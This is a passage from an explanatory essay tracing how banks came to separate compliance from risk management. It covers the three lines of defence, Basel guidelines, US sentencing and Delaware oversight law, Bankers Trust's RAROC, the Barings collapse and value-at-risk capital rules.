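# Origins of the separation between compliance and risk management functions in banking

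## How banks divide the control of risk

Large banks employ two groups of staff to oversee the people who lend, trade and sell. Compliance staff check whether the bank is obeying the laws, regulations and codes of conduct that apply to it. Risk management staff estimate how much the bank could lose on its business, and object when they think it is taking too much risk. Both groups work for the bank but should be independent of the business they check. International guidelines treat compliance and risk management as separate functions, but banks still differ on how far apart to keep them.

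A bank needs staff to manage risk because deposits and borrowing fund most of its loans, and only a small amount of shareholders' money, its capital, absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower or trading partner will not pay what it owes. Market risk is the risk that interest rates, exchange rates or other prices will move against what the bank holds. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Examples include fraud, a payment sent twice and a flood in a data center. Most fines and legal settlements also count as operational losses, so the same breach of the law can appear in both the risk managers' loss figures and the compliance officers' files.

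### Supervisors and the Basel Committee

A supervisor is a public authority that examines banks and can order them to change, even if they have not failed or broken a specific rule. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Citigroup $400 million. *Three lines of defence* (Turner, 2022) recounts that the OCC had found "unsafe or unsound practices" at the bank, including a lack of clearly defined roles and responsibilities. The OCC ordered Citigroup to overhaul both its risk management and its compliance programs, and the bank pledged to spend $1 billion on the work.

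National supervisors coordinate their policies through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of ten countries founded it in 1974, and it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial supervisor, the KNF. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force", and it relies on its members to carry them out at home. Members commit to putting its standards, such as minimum capital requirements, into national rules by an agreed date. The Committee only encourages members to adopt its guidelines in full, and countries do so in various ways. The book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that countries outside the Committee often follow its texts too.

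The Basel Committee's main texts on compliance and risk management functions are guidelines, the weaker category of its publications. A bank is legally required to keep the functions separate only where a legislature or national authority has imposed that duty.

In February 2026 the Basel Committee published a draft of its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), which gathers its guidelines in one place. The Committee cut the material by about 75 percent but tried not to alter any policy. The Bank of Japan announced in November 2026 that the Committee had finalized the collection. The draft is therefore a convenient guide to what the Committee had already asked of banks, mostly in papers from 2005 and 2015, but poor evidence of any new thinking in 2026.

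### The three lines of defense

The usual way to describe who does what is the "three lines of defense", which the Basel Committee's draft *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) sets out as follows.

- **First line:** the business units. They take the risks, and they remain responsible for managing them from day to day.
- **Second line:** the risk management function and the compliance function, both independent of the business units.
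- **Third line:** internal audit, which checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board of directors. Auditors should have no part in designing or running what they check.

The Committee groups risk management, compliance and internal audit together as "control functions". Their job is to give an objective view, so they need independence from management.

Within the second line, risk managers and compliance officers have different jobs. Risk managers identify and measure risks, develop limits for the board to approve, and monitor the bank's positions against those limits. They run a warning system for breaches and, when necessary, challenge decisions that would create a material risk. Compliance officers advise the board and senior management on the law, write guidance, train staff and answer their questions. They also monitor whether people follow the rules, and report on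 how the bank is managing its compliance risk (roughly, the risk of penalties, losses or a damaged reputation from breaking rules). The Basel Committee expressly lists challenging business decisions as a task of risk management, but its chapter on governance lists no equivalent task for compliance. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a compliance officer who can show that a deal is illegal already has a fairly strong argument against it.

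The supervisor is outside all three lines. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, proposed treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, and a post on the RENFORCE Blog (2016) argued that this would improve cooperation between the people who check a bank from inside and outside. The main objection, made by Turner, is that the three lines are a bank's own means of staying within the risks it has chosen to take, and a bank should not need its supervisor for that.

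Nobody seems to know who invented the three lines of defence model. Turner traces its first appearance in a British regulator's documents to 2003, when the Financial Services Authority noted that a number of firms had already adopted it. The model spread without much proof that it works. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, called its origins "opaque" and its effectiveness "untested", and reported the worry that spreading responsibility for risk across so many people leaves nobody accountable. Mabwe, Ring and Webb, in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found that firms did not share an understanding of what the lines were, so some tasks were done twice and others were not done at all.

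The American bank Wells Fargo is the usual example of all three lines failing together. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees opened accounts in customers' names without asking them, and the bank dismissed more than 5,300 people. Turner doubts that the three-lines model itself was to blame. The board's investigation pointed to the sales culture, the freedom given to division heads, and leaders who were unwilling to question a profitable sales model. That seems a fair reading, but it also suggests that no arrangement of control functions can do enough when senior managers want the business those functions should be stopping.

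### A loan to a foreign company

An invented example shows how the second line divides its work. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of core capital is considering lending $400 million for five years to a copper-mining company in another country. A corporate banker in the first line, who knows the client and wants to close the deal, proposes the loan. For large and complex transactions, the Basel Committee wants banks to have a formal approval process that includes risk management, and to wait until they can manage the risks properly.

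Compliance officers first establish who owns the borrower. The company's shares may belong to a holding company in a second country, which belongs to a trust in a third, so the officers trace the chain to the people at its end and compare their names with sanctions lists. US sanctions extend to any company in which sanctioned people together own half or more, so two sanctioned shareholders with 30 and 25 percent are enough to rule out the loan for a bank subject to US law. The officers also look for signs of money laundering by checking where the company's money comes from, whether a politician has a hidden stake, and whether the stated purpose of the loan makes sense. The Basel Committee issued guidance on these customer checks in 2001 and later, as JD Supra reported, merged it into its guidelines on money laundering and terrorist financing.

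Risk managers look at the same company and ask whether it will repay. Say they put the chance of default at 2 percent a year, and expect to lose 45 percent of the money if default happens. The expected loss is then

2% × 45% × $400 million = $3.6 million a year.

If the bank charges 1.5 percentage points more than its own cost of funds, it earns $6 million a year, which leaves $2.4 million after the expected loss to pay the staff and reward the shareholders. That margin is thin, and risk managers might ask for a higher rate or for collateral. They also know that the expected loss is only an average. In any one year the bank will most likely lose nothing, but if the company defaults, the bank will lose about $180 million.

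Risk managers also check for concentration by adding up the bank's lending by industry and by country and comparing the totals with its limits. If the bank has already lent $900 million to other copper producers, a fall in the price of copper could push several of them into default together, and figures for individual loans will not show this. In some banks the chief risk officer (CRO), who heads the function, sits on the committee that approves loans. The Basel Committee sees a drawback in this, since a CRO who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticize it later, and notes that some banks prefer to give the CRO only a veto.

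If neither function objects, the bank makes the loan. Internal auditors have no say in the decision, but a year later they might check the file to see whether the reviews took place and whether anyone acted on them. The supervisor's examiners might read the same file.

On different terms, the loan could be lawful but reckless. Suppose the owners are respectable and no sanctions apply, but the loan is for $1.2 billion and the margin has shrunk to 0.8 of a percentage point. The Basel standard on large exposures caps lending to a single client at 25 percent of core capital, and this loan comes to 24 percent. On the same estimates of default, the bank can expect to lose $10.8 million a year and earn $9.6 million, so it loses money on average even before operating costs. The bank has also lent $900 million to other producers. If a collapse in copper prices ruined all of these borrowers, it would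 lose about $945 million, nearly a fifth of its capital. A compliance officer who checks the loan against the applicable laws may find nothing to object to, so the objection has to come from risk management.

Even if such lending breaks no specific rule, a supervisor might well call it unsafe or unsound, the phrase that the OCC used about Citigroup. In the United States, that is a legal ground for ordering a bank to stop. The Basel guidelines similarly state, in a passage that the firm Starling quotes, that regulatory compliance alone "does not necessarily guarantee that risks are contained".

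The opposite case is a loan that is safe but illegal. The company wants only $50 million and deposits $60 million in cash with the bank as security, so default would cost the bank almost nothing, and concentration is not a concern. But the two sanctioned shareholders, with 30 and 25 percent, are at the end of the ownership chain, so the law prohibits the bank from making the loan even though it is excellent by every measure in the credit file.

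### One kind of work or two

A risk manager could reply that the illegal loan was never safe, because the credit file left out the possible fine. Suppose the fine would be $200 million. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent a year, the expected cost is $2 million, more than the $750,000 that the loan would earn at a margin of 1.5 points, so the bank should refuse. On this view, compliance is a branch of risk management that specializes in one source of loss. But if the chance of discovery is only 0.1 percent, the expected cost falls to $200,000, less than the loan would earn, and by the same reasoning the bank should break the law. A compliance officer would refuse the loan whatever the chance of getting caught, which is probably the best reason to think that the two functions do different kinds of work.

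There are also good reasons to think that compliance and risk management overlap. The Basel Committee defines risk management as covering "all material risks", which would seem to include the risk of breaking the law. Compliance officers also have to estimate probabilities. They cannot trace every owner of every client, so they focus on cases where a violation seems likely or would be serious, much as a credit analyst does with defaults. The two functions even investigate the same people. The Basel Committee (2024) issued guidelines on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivative or similar contract will default. According to Finadium's *BIS tells banks to count close out costs in final CCR guidelines*, the Committee considered thorough due diligence on counterparties, both at the start of the relationship and throughout it, to be one of the critical practices.

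Turner observes that one bank merges its risk and compliance teams to save effort, while another separates them so that each has its own voice before the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, publishes a version of the three lines model for organizations of every kind. According to the GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the 2013 version listed risk management and compliance as separate examples of second-line functions, but the July 2026 version gives no examples. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), the IIA urges audit, risk management and compliance to share their findings while keeping "within their defined roles". In a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals that the IIA cites, only 9 percent said that their organization had a mature effort of this kind under way.

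In the copper loan, risk managers monitor a rule, the 25 percent cap, while compliance officers must judge whether to believe a client's account of who is behind a trust, which no rule can decide for them. This partly contradicts the common shorthand that compliance applies rules and risk management exercises judgment. Whether the shorthand is still useful depends on what regulators wrote when they set up the two functions and on which function could have stopped the failures that followed.

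## Corporate liability and the compliance program

American law gave companies a reason to hire compliance staff decades before the Basel Committee wrote about their work. In the United States, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job at least partly for the company's benefit, even if senior managers knew nothing about it. Managers cannot watch everyone, so they hire people to prevent crimes and detect those that still occur. Losing money on lawful business is not a crime, however large the loss.

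### Early duties of brokers and banks

Securities firms had compliance departments before most banks did. In 1964 Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates brokers, punish a firm for failing to supervise an employee who broke securities law. A firm had a defense if it kept reasonable procedures to prevent and detect violations, so firms needed people to write them and check that brokers followed them. In 1988 Congress also required brokers to keep written policies against the misuse of inside information.

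Banks came under pressure to adopt compliance programs because of money laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to report large cash transactions, but many did so carelessly. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. The following year, Congress made money laundering a crime and told the banking supervisors to require compliance procedures. The rule they issued in January 1987 required every bank to have a written, board-approved program that included internal controls, independent testing, training, and a named person in charge of daily compliance. A bank could break this rule by having a poor program, even if no criminal used its accounts.

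### What counts as an effective program

The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines that federal judges must consult, but need not follow, when sentencing. Its chapter on organizations took effect on November 1, 1991, after several years of study, according to Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. The chapter offered a lower fine to companies that had an effective compliance program when the crime took place. The Commission tightened the criteria for such a program in *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004), partly in response to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

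The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) defines a compliance and ethics program as one "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct". At a minimum, the company must do the following:

1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. Have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive with overall responsibility for it, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board.
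3. Try to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority.
4. Train directors, employees and, where appropriate, outside agents.
5. Monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the program periodically, and let people report suspicions without fear of retaliation.
6. Reward people for following the program and discipline those who do not.
7. Respond to any crime it finds, and change the program if necessary.

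The company must also periodically assess which crimes its employees might commit, and concentrate on the most serious and most likely ones. A company whose salespeople can set prices, for example, needs procedures against price-fixing. Risk managers use a similar method, but this assessment covers only crimes, so a bank could meet all these requirements and still make lawful loans that ruin it.

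One crime does not prove that a compliance program was ineffective. The standard in the guidelines is whether the program was "generally effective", since no program stops every dishonest employee.

### How much a program is worth

To calculate a fine, the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. The judge adds up to 5 more if managers took part in the crime or tolerated it, with more points for larger companies. Similar past misconduct adds 1 or 2 points, as does violating a court order or probation, and obstructing justice adds 3. An effective compliance program takes off 3 points, and reporting the crime,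 cooperating and accepting responsibility can take off up to 5.

The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the judge multiplies the base fine by each to get the range. Take a company with a base fine of $10 million and no aggravating points:

| | Score | Multipliers | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective program | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
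| No effective program, but full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | 0.60 to 1.20 | $6 million to $12 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

The program alone cuts the fine by 60 percent, which saves the company between $6 million and $12 million. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the base fines for inflation, so for crimes committed since November 1, 2026, a $10 million base fine now corresponds to a slightly less serious offense. The adjustment did not change the points or the multipliers, so the calculation still holds.

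The judge also takes away any profit the company has not already given up through restitution or other remedies. If the $10 million was the company's gain, conviction without a compliance program would cost it $20 million to $30 million in all. A company that estimated its chance of conviction at less than one in three would still expect to profit from breaking the law.

The reduction is harder to get when senior people are involved. If an executive of a bank with 5,000 or more employees takes part in the crime, the score rises to 10, the range becomes $20 million to $40 million, and the bank normally loses its credit for the program. It can keep the credit if the people who run the program report directly to the board and had no part in the crime, the program found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the bank promptly told the authorities. The range would then be $14 million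 to $28 million. This gives a bank a financial reason to let its head of compliance report directly to the board without going through the chief executive.

Judges have rarely granted the reduction. Companies with good programs are probably less likely to be convicted, and prosecutors consider the program when they decide whether to bring charges. Prosecutors often settle with large banks, as they did with HSBC in 2012. The guidelines have mattered more as a checklist for prosecutors, and for companies hoping to satisfy them, than as a way for judges to set fines.

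### The directors' duty of oversight

The sentencing guidelines set fines for the company, but directors may in principle also have to pay damages themselves under Delaware law, which governs the boards of most large American companies. Shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and anything they win goes to the company. Such suits rarely succeed. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders generally have to show bad faith or disloyalty.

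William Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, traced the duty of oversight to a 1963 case about antitrust violations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage". The law changed in 1996 with *Caremark*, a case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings law-breaking to their attention. He reasoned partly that no sensible board could ignore the penalties and reductions in the sentencing guidelines. But he reserved liability for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and thought such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

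The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors could be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. It also classed oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, which a charter cannot waive. AmSouth's directors won even though the bank's anti-money-laundering program had failed, because the program had its own staff and the board had monitored it through regular reports.

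For years, it seemed that any board could meet this standard with a committee and written policies. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court reasoned that directors must at least try to oversee the legal obligations most central to the business. The case did not go to trial until March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), it was the first *Caremark* claim to reach trial, and the directors were still likely to win.

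In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware's main corporate court, the Court of Chancery, held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own area of responsibility. The defendant was the company's global head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. By the same logic, a head of compliance who consciously ignored evidence of crime could be personally liable. Courts have continued to allow claims against officers. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a September 2025 decision in which the court largely refused to dismiss claims against former directors and officers of a drug maker over its compliance with federal drug regulation.

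### The Citigroup decision

All of these cases concerned law-breaking or misconduct. After the financial crisis, Citigroup's shareholders tried to apply the same duty to a bank that had taken heavy losses on a bad investment. Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, and it wrote down $18.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2007 alone. The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored years of warnings, including a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of subprime lenders, and downgrades of mortgage bonds.

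Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the oversight claims in February 2009. The shareholders had not identified any wrongdoing inside Citigroup that caused the losses. The warnings they cited were public signs that the market was getting worse, and a director who saw them and kept the investments had at most made a bad decision. He wrote that directors must make sure they would hear about fraud or crime in the company, but that a similar duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different".

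Chandler's main reason was that banks earn money by taking risks. Deciding how much risk to accept for a given return is the core of a director's job, whereas committing fraud is never a legitimate business choice. He also doubted that judges could tell a bad decision from bad luck. A bank may correctly estimate a 1 percent chance of disaster and still suffer one, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If directors had to pay for such losses, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. Chandler added that if directors were liable for failing to foresee the crash, they could by the same logic be liable for failing to profit from it.

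He contrasted the case with one against executives of the insurer AIG that the same court had allowed to proceed two weeks earlier. Both companies had needed a government rescue, but the AIG complaint alleged extensive financial fraud. The only claim that survived against Citigroup's directors concerned the pay package they had given their departing chief executive.

*In re Citigroup* (Gentile and Christensen, 2009) called the decision both the "birth announcement" and the "obituary" of a duty to oversee business risk. Chandler accepted that such a claim might succeed on some facts, but made it even harder to win than an ordinary *Caremark* claim. Gentile and Christensen's law firm had represented Citigroup's directors, but later cases have largely proved the paper right.

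### Objections to the distinction

One objection is that Chandler's worry about hindsight does not apply to every claim about risk. A court does not have to decide whether a bet was wise to ask whether the board had a risk committee and whether it received and read figures on the bank's largest exposures. Under *Caremark*, courts ask much the same about compliance. Chandler partly allowed for this when he said that directors would act in bad faith if they consciously disregarded a duty to stay informed about the company's risks. But the shareholders conceded that Citigroup had risk controls, and the board's audit and risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, so the directors would probably have won even if the law had treated oversight of risk and compliance alike.

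Compliance also involves trade-offs. A board has to decide how much to spend on looking for crime, and no amount will find all of it. Delaware judges largely leave such decisions to directors, as they do with other business decisions. But directors may not continue a practice they know is illegal, however profitable it is, because a director who intends to break the law acts in bad faith. No equivalent rule forbids directors from approving a lawful loan with a high chance of default.

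A more serious objection is that a bank's shareholders do not bear all of its losses. The business judgment rule makes sense if the people who benefit from a risk also bear the losses from it. In late 2008 the US government put $45 billion into Citigroup and guaranteed much of the potential loss on about $300 billion of its assets. The parallel between avoiding a loss and missing a profit also does not hold for banks, because a missed profit does not make a bank fail. These are good reasons to restrain a bank's lawful risks, but they do not show that shareholders should do it through lawsuits. Shareholders may well want more risk than is good for depositors or taxpayers, and a supervisor can act before the loss occurs.

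### The line in recent cases

A recent case about a bank shows how much liability still depends on whether someone broke the law. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of Regions, which had merged with AmSouth in 2006. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues explain in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that Regions had paid $191 million to settle a federal regulator's case over its overdraft charges. About $141 million went to customers, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*, and the rest was a penalty. The judge found that the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, though the shareholder still had to prove the claims.

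Six months later, the directors of the investment bank B. Riley Financial defeated a suit over a loss more than twice as large. The bank had helped to buy out Franchise Group, a retail company whose chief was a friend of B. Riley's founder, and wrote off about $490 million. According to the complaint, the board discussed the deal for just over an hour and used January projections, although much worse ones had arrived three days earlier. In *Marchner v. Riley*, Lori Will (2026) relied on Chandler's reasoning to dismiss the case. She held that falling projections and credit downgrades were "quintessential business risks", not signs of illegal conduct. The fraud that later implicated Franchise Group's chief had taken place at another company, which B. Riley's board had no duty to monitor. Even if the directors had been careless about the deal, the charter excused them from liability.

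Will left some room for claims about the oversight of lawful risks. She said the first part of the *Caremark* test covers a board's system for monitoring both "material corporate risks and legal compliance". A claim might therefore still be possible if a financial firm's board made no attempt to monitor its risks. B. Riley had an audit committee responsible for risk assessment, which satisfied this part of the test. For the second part, which concerns warnings that directors ignore, she required evidence of law-breaking.

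The court has applied the same reasoning to physical safety. In August 2026 it dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors over the panel that blew out of an airliner above Oregon in January 2024. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), shareholders cited "dozens of alleged red flags", but the judge, Morgan Zurn, found that the board had robust reporting systems and had used its judgment about what to do. In 2021 Zurn had allowed a suit over two earlier crashes. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before those crashes, but created one afterward, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) noted. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the shareholders in the later case had not alleged that Boeing's production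 targets were illegal, and keeping those targets despite general safety risks did not show bad faith.

A board can accept a serious hazard and still satisfy Delaware law if it has a working system of oversight and does not ignore evidence of law-breaking. It is uncertain how courts would apply this standard to artificial intelligence. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

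The threat of personal liability gives bank directors a reason to maintain a compliance program and act on what it finds. It gives them much less reason to build a strong risk management function, so the pressure to build one had to come mainly from supervisors and from losses.

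## The chief risk officer and the measurement of losses

A few banks began to measure risk for commercial reasons before supervisors required any bank to have an independent risk management function. They wanted to know which of their businesses earned enough to justify the losses they might cause. Later, derivatives dealers recommended that risk management be independent of the traders, and international capital rules then made this independence a condition.

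### Bankers Trust and the return on risk

In 1950 the largest American banks took few risks. *Bankers Trust and the Birth of Modern Risk Management* (Guill, 2009) reports that cash and US government bonds made up 61 percent of their assets, and business loans only 13 percent. By the 1970s inflation, volatile interest rates, floating currencies and new competitors had made banking riskier. Bankers Trust, a New York bank, did badly in the recession of 1973–75, but its bond and currency trading business was strong.

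Guill, who worked at the bank, traces its new method to a bond trader who had bought and sold some bonds and remarked, "Didn't make any money." By the usual measure, he had not lost any either. But the price could have fallen while he held the bonds, so he had put shareholders' capital at risk and earned nothing for it.

In the late 1970s the bank began to calculate a risk-adjusted return on capital, or RAROC. This is the profit on a position divided by its economic capital, the money the bank would need to absorb a large, unexpected loss on it. At first the bank took economic capital to be the most it could lose in the time it would need to sell. Guill gives an example with three traders:

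| Market | Profit | Economic capital | RAROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $15.75 million | $111.15 million | 14.2% |
| High-yield bonds (from weaker companies) | $29.83 million | $151.29 million | 19.7% |
| Bonds from stronger companies | $24.31 million | $120.67 million | 20.1% |

The high-yield trader made the most money, but the trader in stronger companies' bonds made slightly better use of the bank's capital. (Guill's slide has 23.31 percent for the last figure, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

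Loans were harder to measure because they had no market price. Bankers Trust had its credit officers rate each borrower, looked up how much the prices of traded bonds with the same rating moved, and assumed the loan's value would move about as much. Some bankers considered this heresy, but it let the bank compare lending with trading. The bank found that lending to large, safe companies earned too little for the capital it used, so it did less of it, sold many of the loans it made, and expanded into derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. From 1986 to 1995, its average return on shareholders' equity was 20 percent, the highest of any American commercial bank.

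RAROC helped Bankers Trust estimate how much it could lose on a derivative, but it did not assess whether the customer understood the contract. In the mid-1990s corporate customers complained about derivatives the bank had sold them, and it paid $10 million over the conduct of some employees. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *A Brief History of Modern Banking*, Bankers Trust lost more than $2 billion in late 1998 and early 1999, after it had agreed to sell itself to Deutsche Bank.

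### The call for independent risk managers

According to American Banker's *New World, Old Think for Risk Control?*, Dan Borge, who designed RAROC, spent much of each day on the trading floor, examining individual transactions and discussing them with the traders. This kept him well informed, but someone who works so closely with traders may find it hard to oppose them. Traders also have a reason to understate their risks if their bonuses depend on profits, and in a thinly traded market they may be the only people who can value a position.

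In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of bankers, officials and economists, published a report on derivatives. Dealers and users of derivatives had written it. Regulators were then considering minimum capital requirements for these instruments. Only four of the report's 24 recommendations were for regulators, according to American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market, study says*. The other 20 were for the industry, including one that firms should have independent staff to evaluate risk. A week later David Mullins, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed many of these ideas. American Banker's *Market must curb derivatives' risks, a regulator warns, or government will* reports that he also expected regulators to write their own rules if firms did not adopt such practices.

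Supervisors soon repeated the advice. The Basel Committee's *Risk Management Guidelines for Derivatives* (1994) had a section on independent risk management functions. In 1995, Luxembourg's supervisor, now called the CSSF, told banks with important trading activities to set up such a function.

The title of chief risk officer dates from the same period. In 1993 James Lam took it at a capital markets business of GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. Stanford Law School's biographical page *James Lam* calls him the first person recognized as a CRO. At GE Capital he oversaw trading and risk management, but also ran finance, technology and operations, so his job was much broader than measuring losses. Borge and others had done similar work without the title. The title probably added rank, since a "chief" officer can argue with the head of a trading business as an equal.

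### Value at risk

A CRO who oversees bonds, currencies and shares needs a common unit to compare them. Around 1990 JPMorgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, asked for a daily report on the risks of the whole firm. In October 1994 the bank published its method, RiskMetrics, in a fifty-page document with free data on about twenty markets. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the method became the benchmark for measuring financial risk.

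The central figure in such reports is value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should not exceed over a set period at a stated probability. A bank can calculate it in four steps:

1. List the bank's positions and the prices and interest rates that affect their value.
2. Use past data to estimate how much each price usually moves in a day, and how closely the prices move together.
3. Combine these estimates to find how likely each possible gain or loss on the whole portfolio is.
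4. Find the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. This is the one-day VaR at 99 percent.

Suppose a bank holds a single position worth $100 million with a daily volatility of 1 percent, which means that the standard deviation of its daily gains and losses is $1 million. If these follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the loss will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1 percent of days. The one-day VaR is then

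2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

The bank should expect to lose more than this on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

With several positions, VaR depends on the correlations between them. If the bank instead holds two positions of $50 million, each with the same 1 percent volatility, and their prices move independently, a loss on one will often coincide with a gain on the other. Each position has a VaR of about $1.17 million, but their combined VaR is only $1.65 million. Risk managers can set a VaR limit for a trading desk or for the whole bank, and check daily whether the traders are within it.

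### The collapse of Barings

VaR is accurate only if the bank's record of its own positions is accurate. In February 1995 Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed because of Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore. He was authorized to conduct arbitrage, buying Japanese futures on one exchange and selling the same contracts on another at a slightly higher price. This should have carried little risk because the two positions offset each other. In fact Leeson had been betting on the direction of Japanese markets for two and a half years.

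Nick Leeson could hide his trading losses at Barings because he was in charge of both trading and the back office, which records and settles trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes the official British inquiry's findings. At the end of 1994, Leeson had hidden losses of more than £200 million, while Barings' draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million. The losses reached £827 million by February 27, 1995, and the cost of closing out his positions brought the total to £927 million. The whole group had only about £350 million of capital.

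A VaR model would probably not have saved Barings. If London had calculated VaR from the positions it knew about, the two sides of each arbitrage would have canceled out, leaving a figure close to zero. But other signs were visible. At one point, managers acknowledged that Leeson's supposedly low-risk trades produced more than 60 percent of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. By late February, Barings had sent his unit funds equal to twice the group's capital. Anyone used to weighing return against risk should have asked how such a safe business could earn so much. The inquiry thought the same, and a government statement in Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, said that managers should have treated the profits as "abnormal and questionable".

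Both compliance and risk management failed at Barings. Leeson broke the bank's rules and falsified records, which compliance officers and auditors are supposed to detect, and internal auditors had pointed out many of the weaknesses in August 1994. He also took enormous market risks that no independent person measured. The inquiry recommended both a clear separation of duties and independent risk management. The Group of Thirty and the Basel Committee had already called for independent risk managers, and the collapse made their case much harder to ignore.

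### The capital charge

Since 1988 the Basel Committee's capital rules had covered credit risk but not market risk. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the amendment of January 1996 let a bank do so if its supervisor approved. Banks could choose the type of model, but had to calculate value at risk (VaR) every day at a 99 percent confidence level, using at least a year of data and a price shock equivalent to ten days of trading.

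A bank could scale up its one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten. If each day's price change is independent of the one before, some gains and losses cancel out, so risk grows more slowly than time. For the $100 million position, the ten-day VaR is

√10 × $2.33 million = $7.37 million.

The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average over the last sixty business days. If neither the position nor its volatility has changed in that time, the charge is

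3 × $7.37 million = $22.1 million,

or more than nine times the one-day VaR. The bank also needed capital for specific risk, the risk that a particular share or bond would lose value for reasons of its own, which most models did not cover well.

To check the models, banks had to compare each day's VaR with the actual result, a process called backtesting. According to OCC's *Risk-based Capital; Market Risk* (1996), a US bank whose losses exceeded its one-day VaR on five or more of the last 250 days had to increase its multiplier from three to up to four. At four, the charge in the example would be $29.5 million. The test was fairly lenient on bad models and could also penalize good ones, since even an accurate model has about an 11 percent chance of five or more such days. Banks could also leave out days with sudden, abnormal moves in interest or exchange rates, major political events or natural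 disasters. That exception seems too generous, because a bank most needs its capital on those days.

### What value at risk leaves out

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was far too high. The US agencies' final rule, in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), notes that many commenters wanted a minimum of one. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defended three partly because of weaknesses in the models themselves:

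- Extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies.
- Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, so the past is not always a good guide.
- Banks usually measure their positions at the end of the day and miss risks that traders take during it.
- Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events.
- Many models simplify the valuation of complex products, such as options.

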